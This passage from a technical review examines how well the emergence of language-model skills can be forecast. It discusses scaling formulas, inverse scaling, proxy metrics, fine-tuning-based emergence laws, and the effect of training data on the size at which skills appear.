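This version sensibly allows families to differ in how much capability they get from a given amount of compute, since LaMDA and GPT-3 differed so much in arithmetic at nearly equal compute. But the formula assumes that β and γ are the same for all families, so it predicts equal scores on the new task for any two models with equal S, whatever their training data. A family trained on unusually little code would break that assumption on a programming test. The approach also assumes that published scores are comparable, although developers use different prompts and scoring rules.

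Finally, the method needs scores that reflect the models' abilities. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, point out that most forecasting methods need either a family of models at several scales or benchmark scores well above the floor across a broad population of models. If nearly every public model scores at chance on a new test, the test can't be related to S. Bhagia and colleagues add that a later method of this type, which also pools different model families, is less accurate for planning any single family.

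### How many tasks follow a trend?

The ladder and the Apple study both used a small number of popular benchmarks. Lourie and colleagues looked at a broader set. They took published results from 2024 for models trained on several text collections and tested on 46 tasks, and checked how many of the tasks fitted the formula

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b,$$

where y is the task score and x measures how badly the model predicts a held-out text. Only 18 of the 46, or 39%, improved smoothly enough. The other 28 got worse with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated too much, showed no trend, or improved in a sudden burst.

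Lourie and colleagues tested how well one kind of curve describes the results, not how far off a forecast would have been, so it overstates their finding to call the 39% the share of tasks that scale reliably, as people sometimes do. They say the tasks with a burst of improvement fit an S-curve better, which is what the ladder uses. Some of the noisy tasks might also look smoother with more test questions. Still, the tasks came from standard collections, so a developer can't assume that an arbitrary benchmark will behave like HellaSwag.

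The same task can also change category when someone else tests it. Lourie and colleagues compared two projects that trained models on some of the same text collections and shared ten benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, one project's models improved smoothly while the other's scores went up and down, perhaps partly because the second project's version of the test had fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss, but a trend appeared across the other project's wider range. One software package for running these tests had the wrong answers marked as correct for Social IQa, which would make any forecast based on its scores unreliable.

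BoolQ was also one of the two tests that Bhagia and colleagues set aside as noisy, although their method happened to predict its score to within 2%.

The relationship between loss and task scores also depends on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a web collection, with models trained on another collection, RedPajama. At a given loss on C4 text, both groups had the same HellaSwag scores, but at a given loss on program code, the C4 models appeared much better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which group appeared better.

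That fits with Du and colleagues' finding that models trained on the same data mixture get equal scores when their loss is equal. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites later work in which the match between loss and skill held across changes in scale, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the training data stayed the same. A developer with a fixed data mixture is therefore in a much better position than an outsider who compares models from different companies. But a fixed mixture isn't enough, since most of the 46 tasks were irregular even when the training text and the measuring text were held constant.

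### Curves that fall or turn

Larger models do worse on some tasks. This is called inverse scaling, after the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for finding such tasks, and McKenzie and colleagues published on it in 2023. That year, Wei and colleagues reported that performance can fall at first and then rise again in still larger models, in a U-shaped curve.

Most forecasting formulas can't represent a U-shaped curve. The Apple formula can only rise with compute when A and α are positive. The ladder's first step doesn't allow task loss to get worse when its constants are positive, as they normally are, and its second step can represent a decline only if task loss gets worse. Either formula would give a flat line at best if it were fitted to models on the falling side of a U. A straight line would be worse, because it would predict that the decline continues. Lourie and colleagues mention a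 more flexible formula with a break in the middle, but small models that all lie before the break can't show where it will come.

A claim that larger models are worse at something therefore has the same weakness as a claim that a skill needs 13 billion parameters. It is based on the models somebody tested and may not hold for the next size up.

The scoring explains some of these odd shapes and some of the sudden jumps. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, a careful choice of measure reduces the irregularity but doesn't remove it. Luck in training explains other odd shapes, such as the U-shaped curve in the counting experiment by Zhao, Qin and colleagues.

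### Forecasting the rest of a training run

If no single formula fits all these shapes, a forecaster can try to learn them from past training runs. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, NeuNeu, to predict how a model's accuracy curve will continue. Its inputs are the model's accuracy at each checkpoint so far, the compute used between checkpoints, and the probabilities the model currently assigns to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. It receives those probabilities individually instead of as an average, because two models with the same average loss may be good at predicting different things. It outputs a forecast with a range around it.

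The researchers trained NeuNeu on 144 public training runs, covering 24 text collections and six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters, with scores on 66 tasks. They then tested it on runs it had not been trained on, giving it the first 20% of each and comparing its forecasts with the remaining 80%. Some of these runs were for much larger models, with up to 12 billion parameters, and one had a different kind of architecture.

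NeuNeu's forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. The usual method, which fits an S-curve from average loss to accuracy, was off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true later loss, which a real forecaster would have to estimate. NeuNeu also gave ranges meant to contain 80% of the results, and they contained 77.6%. It correctly predicted which of two runs would end up better on a task 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-curve.

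Most of the advantage seems to come from knowing how the model in question has done so far. A version of NeuNeu without any information about loss achieved roughly 90% of the improvement. The individual probabilities accounted for the remaining 10%, and giving the network average probabilities instead did not help. The S-curve was not given the model's past results, so the headline figures are weaker evidence for neural networks over formulas than they appear.

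NeuNeu's task also differs from the ladder's. NeuNeu needs the first fifth of the run it forecasts, while the ladder needs nothing from the target run and uses 1% as much compute as that run. NeuNeu is useful for deciding whether to continue a run, but only after much of the money for that run has been spent.

Small prediction errors can be unimpressive when scores hardly vary, so judging a forecast requires knowing how much the scores varied. On MMLU, always predicting the average score from the training runs would have missed by 3.9 points. The S-curve missed by 3.6 points, barely better, and NeuNeu missed by 2.0.

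### When the small models are still at chance

None of these results shows that a developer can foresee a skill that the small models lack. At a loss of 1.2, the ladder's S-curve from earlier, with k = −10 and L₀ = 0.8, gives an accuracy of 26.3%, and a curve with k = −20 and L₀ = 0.9 gives 25.2%. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a score by more than this 1.1-point gap. But at a loss of 0.8, the first curve gives 62.5% and the second gives 91%. If all the small models have a loss of 1.2 or higher, the developer can't tell from their accuracy which curve is right, however well the first step predicts the loss.

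Krajewski and colleagues, whose forecasts succeeded, avoided this situation by fitting their formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. They report that forecasts become unreliable below a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. When they trained models on C4 alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, so they had no runs to fit for those tasks.

Bhagia and colleagues avoided this problem by using a version of MMLU in which the model never sees the list of options. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to the text of each possible answer and counts the most probable one as its choice. Small models beat chance in this format. In the usual version, the model reads all four options and replies with a letter, which Bhagia and colleagues say models can't do until they have several billion parameters, more than any model on the ladder.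 They found these scores harder to extrapolate and left them mostly to future work. Their error of about 1% therefore applies to an easier version of MMLU than the usual one.

When small models score at chance on a task, predicting how larger models will do requires a measure that still changes from one small model to the next. To find one, PassUntil samples thousands of attempts, Slice-and-Sandwich separates easy questions from hard ones, and other researchers have used fine-tuning.

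Patel and colleagues let the model read a worked solution by an expert, who can be a person or a stronger model. At each token t they compute a measure mₜ, for example 1 if the expert's token is among the model's five likeliest and 0 otherwise. They then take a weighted average,

$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,m_t}{\sum_t w_t},$$

where the weights wₜ might favour rare tokens, or places where the model is uncertain. Ten measures and eight sets of weights give 80 possible scores, which they call proxy metrics. Because the solution includes the working, this avoids the trouble that the log-probability of a bare answer has with models that work things out first. The method also needs only one pass through the text, with no sampling.

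Patel and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to skills on which small models score at chance. They used tiny models to predict which of 25 text collections would produce the 1-billion-parameter models that did best on ten standard tests. The tiny models' benchmark scores were at chance or too noisy to use, but the best proxy metric still ranked more than 85% of the pairs of collections correctly. The tiny models took about a hundred-thousandth of the larger models' compute. Benchmark scores would need about 10,000 times more compute than the proxy metric did to predict the rankings as well.

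Random guessing would get 50% of the pairs right, so the tiny models clearly contained useful information about skills they couldn't yet show. But the researchers picked the best of 80 metrics after seeing the results, and someone choosing one in advance would probably do a little worse. A ranking of text collections also can't be used to predict the larger model's score, or the size at which scores will start to rise.

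Proxy metrics helped less with forecasting actual scores. Patel and colleagues used the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, to predict its accuracy at step 1.4 million on the ten standard tests. The forecasts from proxy metrics were off by 2.4 points on average, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. But they were the most accurate on only five of the ten tests. On ARC-Easy they were off by 4.9 points and the loss forecast by only 0.1, so the paper's description of them as "comparable" on the tests where they did worse is generous.

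For hard reasoning tests, such as olympiad programming, they showed that the proxy metrics follow a smooth curve during training, but they made no forecast of accuracy. In a separate experiment, a combination of the metrics ranked 18 finished reasoning models on such tests fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. This helps someone choose between existing models, but it doesn't show when a model that fails every olympiad problem will start to solve some.

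Another approach is to ask which skill models usually learn next. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, through up to a trillion tokens of training. They tested checkpoints on 91 small tasks and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task, 80% in the main comparison. The models learned copying first, then simple operations on words, then logic, simple facts and translation, and finally multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning.

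The models learned the tasks in much the same order, even when their training text was very different. The rank correlation between two models averaged 0.81 across the 45 pairs, and the lowest was 0.64. Some of the agreement may be trivial, because all the tasks a model never learned tied for last place, and nearly every model failed to learn certain tasks. The agreement also dropped sharply when the researchers measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed accuracy.

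Liu and colleagues built 38 of the tasks by combining simpler ones, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. A model usually learned the parts before the combination, but in 22 of 76 cases it passed the combined task before at least one of the parts.

If models learn skills in a stable order, that order could help testers anticipate a skill on which a model still scores at chance. When a model has just learned to translate single words, for example, a tester might start watching for success on tasks that combine translation with another skill. But testers can't tell from the order how much more training that will take, and the models differed considerably in when they learned each skill.

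Liu and colleagues also predicted the whole learning curve of a combined task from the curves of tasks that the model handles in a similar way internally, with an R² of 0.68 to 0.84. The model must already be able to do the combined task, because they identified similar tasks using prompts it had answered correctly. They also predicted the score at each moment in training from the other tasks' scores at that same moment. The method can reconstruct how a model learned a skill without testing every checkpoint, but it isn't a forecast in the ordinary sense, and a developer whose models all still fail the task couldn't use it.

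## What does fine-tuning reveal about a skill that prompting does not show?

A model that scores at chance when prompted may do much better after fine-tuning on the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to turn this into a forecasting method. They found that fine-tuning moves a task's emergence threshold towards weaker models, and that more examples move it further. They used these shifts to estimate where the threshold would lie with prompting alone.

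### Fine-tuning OpenLLaMA

The researchers used OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA that has public checkpoints for models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They tested the models on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, in which a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. With few-shot prompting, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored at or close to chance on all four tests, while the two larger models rose above chance before the end of their training. The researchers could therefore check forecasts made from the small model against the larger models' results.

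They measured scale by pre-training loss, and models of different sizes with equal loss again got similar scores, both before and after fine-tuning. On MMLU and GSM8K, the fine-tuned models' scores still stayed flat and then rose as loss fell, but the rise began at a higher loss. On CoLA, fine-tuning on the full set of examples moved the threshold so far that even the earliest checkpoint was past it.

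Changing the prompt had no such effect. On MMLU, the threshold was about the same with five solved examples as with none. It also did not shift with prefix tuning, which trains a few vectors placed before the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Snell and colleagues note that hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt might have a larger effect.

### The emergence law

For a fixed number of fine-tuning examples, the method describes the score as

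$$\text{score} = A\cdot\max(E-L,\,0)+B,$$

where L is the model's pre-training loss and E is the threshold. Models with a loss above E get the floor score B. Below E, the score rises in a straight line with slope A. The threshold depends on the number of examples D:

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C.$$

Snell and colleagues call this the emergence law. They fit all its constants jointly to the results of the fine-tuned small models, then set D to the number of examples in the prompt, between five and seven.

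Suppose k = 0.001, α = 3 and C = 1.83. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, a model needs a loss below 2.45 to beat chance. After 500 examples, the threshold is 2.07, and after 50, it is 1.89. With five examples it is 1.83, which is the forecast for prompting. The curve is nearly flat when D is small, which fits the finding that the forecasts hardly changed when the researchers set D to 1 or to twice the number of examples in the prompt.

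Showing a model five examples in a prompt is not obviously equivalent to training it on five. We have to judge the assumption that they are equivalent by whether the forecasts based on it come true.

The method also takes a lot of fine-tuning. For MMLU, the researchers fine-tuned six checkpoints, each on the full set of examples and on two random samples at each of six smaller sizes, for a total of 78 runs. They gave the most weight to the runs with the fewest examples, since those are closest to prompting.

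### How good were the forecasts?

The table gives the thresholds as losses in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. The last column shows how much more compute the earliest model past the threshold used than the best of the models needed for a successful forecast.

| Test | Forecast | Actual threshold | Error | 90% interval | Reach in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 1.825–1.869 | 4.3 times |
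| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 1.813–2.003 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 1.712–1.804 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.9 times |

Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the actual threshold, and all four did. That margin is fairly generous, since it equals the difference between Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 13 billion and 34 billion parameters, by the figures they use. The actual errors were smaller, but on MMLU and CoLA the 90% intervals were too narrow to contain the actual threshold. On CoLA the skill also appeared earlier than forecast, which is the worse mistake if the forecast is meant as a warning.

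The forecasts were also fragile. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out the last checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats, about four times the difference between the 7- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 models. Using only one of the two random samples of each size gave an error of 1.557 nats, while using only the other gave 0.035. In the bad cases, the intervals excluded the right answer by a wide margin, so a forecaster would have had no sign of the error. The reach of 3.9 on GSM8K also has a caveat, since the forecast narrowly failed without the last three checkpoints but succeeded without the last four.

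The researchers knew all four results in advance and compared possible formulas on the same four tests, so the errors on a new test would probably be larger.

### Two trial uses

OpenLLaMA's two versions were trained on different mixtures of text. Snell and colleagues used the emergence law to predict the loss on the web collection C4 at which each version would start to beat chance on MMLU. They predicted 2.254 for version 1 and 2.311 for version 2, and the actual values were 2.226 and 2.318. They correctly predicted that version 2 would beat chance first, at a higher loss, and they conclude that its training mixture is probably better.

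But version 2 also has a different tokenizer, so the two losses aren't directly comparable. And a threshold at a higher loss doesn't show which version needs less compute to reach its threshold.

In their other trial, Snell and colleagues forecast a result that was not yet known. They used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. When prompted, LLaMA 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters solved 0.04% of the problems, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned all three and predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Another way of estimating the uncertainty gave 225 to 830 billion. Checking the forecast would require a much larger LLaMA 2 trained on the same data. The forecast also assumes that the 70-billion-parameter model had not begun to improve, but it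 may have, since it solved four times as many problems as the smaller ones.

### The same practice for every model

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) gives stronger support for the basic finding, though it was not a forecasting study. It compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, none of them tuned for chat. At equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

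The researchers suspected that developers had begun to include exam-style questions and similar material in pre-training. They call this training on the test task, which is different from leaking the test questions themselves. To equalize the models' preparation, they fine-tuned every model on the same practice material. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. After this fine-tuning, the newer models had no significant advantage over the older ones.

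Fine-tuning on practice questions also lowered the compute at which scores began to improve. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise at about 10²² FLOP, the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions, they began to rise at about 6×10²⁰ FLOP, a seventeenth of the compute and the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Accuracy also came much closer to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, with R² rising from 0.63 to 0.95. Every Pythia model was at chance on MMLU before this fine-tuning, so one might have concluded that making Pythia larger did not help. After it, the Pythia models followed nearly the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5.

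Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues write in one version of their abstract that instances of emergence "largely vanish" after this adjustment. They write in the latest version that these instances "disappear gradually" as models train more, which is more accurate, since training on 64,000 questions lowered the MMLU threshold but did not remove it.

Much of the newer models' improvement on MMLU seems to have come from being better at answering questions with lettered options. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the models on MMLU without listed options, the newer ones had no significant lead even before practice. When they rewrote ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag with lettered options, a lead appeared on those tests too, and practice removed it.

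*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) provides similar evidence by tracking when a model became competent at different kinds of factual question. The model could complete factual sentences after 70,000 training steps, but could not handle multiple-choice questions until 99,000, or negated ones until 868,000. A model can therefore reach a threshold on MMLU well after it has learned some of the facts.

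### Does fine-tuning uncover a skill or teach it?

If a model fails at a task when prompted but succeeds after fine-tuning, it may already have had the skill, or it may have learned it from the fine-tuning examples. Accuracy alone can't show which happened, because in either case it starts at chance and improves.

For MMLU, practice probably mostly uncovered knowledge the models already had. Wang and Heckel (2026) point out in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that the practice questions Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used are largely about reading comprehension. Such questions are unlikely to have taught the models much law or history. Snell and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuned on MMLU's own test questions and evaluated on its validation questions, so their models could have learned some relevant facts.

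Wang and Heckel went further and removed nearly all the answers from the practice material. A model first trains on a single question with a known answer, to learn what kind of reply to give. It then answers each benchmark question many times and is rewarded for its most common answer. On MATH500, a set of competition-style maths problems, one Llama model with 3 billion parameters went from a published score of 0.6% to 40.5%. The gap between it and a version fine-tuned for reasoning shrank from 49 points to 6. One worked answer can't have taught the model to solve 40% of MATH500, although differences in testing may account for part of the change, because the scores before practice came from other papers.

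The method can only strengthen answers a model already tends to give, which are sometimes bad. When Wang and Heckel left out the solved example on a medical diagnosis test, a small Qwen model ended up answering "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time.

Fine-tuning can also work by changing very little, which suggests that the skill is mostly in place beforehand. Snell and colleagues tried LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction to the network's matrices. In the smallest version, rank 1, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is one column multiplied by one row, so training sets 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. This moved the MMLU threshold about as far as full fine-tuning did. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of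 the improvement from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovers 95%.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much a model has to learn from the examples. Their measure adds up how much worse the model does on each new example than it will do at the end of training:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right).$$

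Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose two models start out guessing on yes-or-no questions, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and answer perfectly after 1,000 examples. One needs only a single example to identify the task, so its total is 1 bit. The other improves steadily, and its total is about 500 bits. Both models have the same accuracy before training and the same accuracy after it, but only the second had much to learn. If the answers were random, the examples would contain nothing that helps with new questions, so the total would be close to zero. It could be negative if the model trained so long that it got worse on new questions.

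*Bits That Count* applies this measure to arithmetic, reading, science questions and multi-step reasoning. It finds that uncovering a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level, and that a single example sometimes brings out much of a model's best performance.

By that standard, the evidence on moving thresholds is mixed. Snell and colleagues' smallest useful sets often had a few hundred examples, and larger sets moved the threshold further. This looks more like teaching, although a weak model might also need many examples to bring out a skill it half has. On GSM8K, 600,000 maths problems could have taught the models some mathematics. Even a small number of examples would be ambiguous without a comparison, because some skills are easy to learn from scratch. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026)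 therefore compares the model with control models of similar size that are thought to lack the behaviour. It trains a random fraction of each model's parameters and checks how close the result comes to full fine-tuning.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) trained a model to match medical terms with their code numbers. The model learned pairs faster and more accurately when it already partly knew them.

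A model may also have only part of a skill before fine-tuning. The patching test by Baherwani and colleagues found models that had nearly everything a simple task needed except the right attention patterns. If fine-tuning supplies the missing part, the model learns something small that lets it use much of the ability it already had. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning speeds up this kind of change or brings out a finished skill, and their forecasts don't depend on the answer. But anyone who concludes from a fine-tuned score that a small model "has" a skill needs to know how much the fine-tuning examples contributed.

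### Tasks that combine many skills

Most of the evidence comes from short questions, but the method isn't limited to the simplest tasks, since GSM8K takes several steps of reasoning and APPS takes more. Snell and colleagues warn that it may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on many tasks at once, with limited data, often did little to improve a model's general abilities.

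Exact-match scoring can also hide improvement on long tasks. If a model completes each step of a ten-step job with a probability of 30%, its chance of finishing the job is 0.0006%. If fine-tuning doubles its success on every step to 60%, that chance is still only 0.6%, and the model would fail all 100 jobs in a test more than half the time. The threshold would then seem unchanged, even though the model had improved greatly at every step.

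Finding suitable examples is another obstacle. A tester can find thousands of exam questions with answers, but perhaps not a few hundred complete solutions to a research problem. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections, its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16% depending on the collection. Their method needs only one solved example, but they say it suits code generation poorly, because agreement among a model's programs does not reliably show that they work. They have not tried it on tasks where a model must gather information as it goes.

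### Is four times the compute enough warning?

In the GPT-3 family, the 175-billion-parameter model used more than 13 times the compute of the next smaller one. A forecast that works up to four times the smaller model's compute would have reached less than a third of the larger model's. On CommonsenseQA and CoLA, the forecast worked only up to about twice the compute, which wouldn't have been much use to a developer planning the next model.

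Being able to predict a skill at four times the compute is more useful within a single training run. A developer could fine-tune checkpoints from the first quarter of the run to estimate whether a skill will appear before the end. The developer would learn only where scores start to rise, not how fast they rise afterward, because Snell and colleagues designed the method to find the threshold.

Changes inside the network may give a more precise warning of a new skill, but a later one. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) looked for internal changes that precede particular skills in small models. The signal typically came 84% of the way to the skill's appearance, so training had to continue for about 19% longer before the skill appeared. In an artificial language designed to trigger the simplest version of the signal, that version gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the skill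 could not develop, though a stricter version gave none. The approach also requires knowing in advance which internal change to look for, which nobody yet knows for most skills.

Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts cover a much smaller increase in compute than OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast, which covered a thousandfold increase. But OpenAI's forecast concerned programming problems that the small models could sometimes solve. No one has predicted nearly that far ahead for a skill on which the small models still score at chance.

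## How does training data change the size at which a skill appears?

PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, did little better than guessing. It also used less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues think the training text may be one reason, since PaLM's contained more code and more multilingual text than LaMDA's. But PaLM also encoded numbers digit by digit, and its architecture was different too. Finding out which difference mattered would take many training runs, which Wei and colleagues considered too expensive.

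The amount of training text is another possible reason. PaLM's 2.9×10²³ FLOP correspond to about 780 billion training tokens, or 13 per parameter, assuming six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 used slightly more compute but trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than 2 per parameter.

Wei and colleagues note that a model needed both PaLM's training data and 62 billion parameters to answer BIG-Bench's questions in Persian. To separate the effects of data and size, researchers have to change one while holding the other fixed. They have mostly done this with much smaller models.

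### MMLU at about a billion parameters

Developers have reported MMLU scores for enough models to track the threshold over time. In the GPT-3 family, only the 175-billion-parameter model beat chance (25%). Meta's Llama 2 scored 45.3% with 7 billion parameters in 2023, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 47.5% with half a billion in 2024, according to a list in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). The size needed for roughly that score fell by a factor of 14 in one year.

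The next table covers small open models and is based on figures in *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025). A base model has only been pre-trained, while a tuned model has also been trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU, base | MMLU, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 12,000 | 1.7×10²³ | 60.0% | 59.7% |
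| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 11 trillion | 6,500 | 1.1×10²³ | 50.1% | 49.2% |
| OLMo 2 | 1.5 billion | 4 trillion | 2,700 | 3.6×10²² | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.2 billion | 9 trillion | 7,500 | 6.7×10²² | 31.2% | 45.6% |
| Gamayun | 1.5 billion | 2.6 trillion | 1,700 | 2.7×10²² | 29.0% | 46.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 2,000 | 1.2×10²² | 23.0% | 39.8% |

These models have less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, but OLMo 2 used about a ninth of GPT-3's compute and Qwen2.5 used more than half. So the threshold has fallen much further in parameters than in compute. The compute figures leave out any compute the developers used to generate training data.

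The OLMo 2 result is also a reason to revise Bhagia and colleagues' claim that models need several billion parameters before they can answer MMLU questions by letter. The model in the table is hardly larger than the biggest one on their ladder, but it was trained on 2,700 tokens per parameter, compared with at most 200 for theirs, and it scored well above chance in that format.

MMLU scores from different developers are only roughly comparable, because the test format strongly affects them. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report for the Metis-1.6 models, tested many base models under identical conditions. Given five solved examples, two of them scored 43.3% and 76.7%, a gap of 33 points. When the models had to rate the text of each answer instead of choosing among listed options, the same two scored 38.8% and 48.0%, a gap of 9 points.

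Comparing models in the series can't isolate the effect of data either, because architectures and training methods changed along with the training text. Gemma 3, for example, was trained to match a larger model's predictions instead of using ordinary next-token prediction.

### More text per parameter

The simplest way to change the data is to train a model of fixed size for longer. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracked how the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model performed on logical deduction, a task that requires putting things in order from several clues. The model scored 0% up to step 10,000 (about 20 billion tokens), 24% at step 50,000 (about 100 billion) and 50% at step 143,000 (about 300 billion). A tester who saw only the checkpoint at step 10,000 might have concluded that 2.8 billion parameters are too few for the task.

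Some of that rise may be a matter of format, since the task is multiple-choice and even guessing would score above zero.

More of the same text doesn't improve all skills equally. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and online search, tested 54 checkpoints saved between 0.04 and 4.19 trillion training tokens, with no further tuning. The gains from broad pre-training became increasingly uneven across skills, so the developers switched to a data mixture chosen for particular abilities. Some tests had as few as 50 items, so they treat the small movements on several curves as noise.

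### Better-selected text

*MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that carefully selecting training text can greatly reduce the amount needed. The researchers picked about 2 trillion tokens from public collections and resampled them to train on 4.2 trillion. Their 950-million-parameter model scored 15.5 on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, while OLMo 2 with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.6 and SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion scored 0.3. OLMo 2 had trained on nearly as many tokens and SmolLM2 on more than twice as many, so neither model size nor the amount of training text explains the lead. But the new model was also trained further for reasoning after pre-training, and the scores don't show how much that contributed.

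The model also equalled or beat Qwen3-0.6B on several reasoning tests after training on 11.7% as many tokens. It used about 18% as much compute, a slightly higher share because it has more parameters than Qwen3-0.6B.

*MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes an even smaller model, with 300 million parameters, and states that better data and training schedules matter "much more than simply increasing training tokens" at this size. The Alibaba team labelled each document by subject, quality, information density, difficulty and style, and chose a different mixture for each of four training stages. They still trained the model on a large amount of data, about 4.1 trillion tokens, or nearly 14,000 per parameter.

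A controlled comparison requires training the same model on different texts. In *DataDecide*, the largest public comparison of this kind, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 text collections with three seeds each, always with about 100 tokens per parameter. Some collections differed only in how strictly their web pages had been filtered, and others in whether they included code, mathematics or forum posts.

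The researchers compared all 300 pairs of the 25 collections, checking whether the one that gave better small models also gave better 1-billion-parameter models, averaged over ten multiple-choice tests. Results from models with 150 million parameters, which take about 2% of the compute, correctly predicted the better collection in roughly 80% of the pairs and were wrong in about 60. Some of these errors must be noise, because the scores of 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. But Magnusson and colleagues also often saw the curves of two collections cross as the models grew, so the better collection for a small model is not always better for a larger one.

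The choice of training data can affect a skill before models succeed at it. On two sets of programming problems, small models' success rates did not help in choosing a training dataset, but choosing by the probability these models gave to correct programs led to the right dataset about 80% of the time. The same measure did not help on two sets of maths problems.

The benefit of better data may also shrink with size. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) trained tiny networks on artificial sequences before ordinary text. At 0.15 million parameters, their perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 1.25 points lower than that of networks that started on ordinary text. The lead was 0.27 points at 0.69 million parameters and 0.20 at 3.36 million. However, the larger networks had less artificial data per parameter, so it is unclear whether more of it would have maintained the lead.

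Judging by the title of *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the benefit of such early training seems to last in much larger models, with 500 million to 7 billion parameters. The evidence that it makes particular skills appear earlier is weak. Baherwani and colleagues tried two kinds of artificial data. With one kind, a single run learned to choose the correct name from two within 5,000 steps, and no run without that kind did. They say they would need a larger sample to draw conclusions.

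### More examples of the skill

Developers can also keep the model and the total amount of text fixed and raise the share that teaches a particular skill. In the Harvard experiment with damaged Qwen2.5 models, most runs relearned how to answer MMLU only when the share of practice questions was higher. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, measured how such a share changes the critical model size.

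Researchers invented 320,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer, and mixed their biographies into educational web text. They trained models with 14 to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, then tested how accurately the models completed sentences about these people. At each share of biographies in the training data from 10% to 40%, accuracy was near zero in the smaller models and rose quickly to above 60% past a certain size. That size was smaller when biographies made up more of the data. The jump also appeared in the models' loss, so exact-match scoring didn't cause it.

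The share of biographies in the training text also had a threshold. Models with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and improved steadily above 30%. Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the text, the researchers trained a model of the same size for 16 times as long, until it had processed each biography about 3,000 times, and accuracy stayed near zero.

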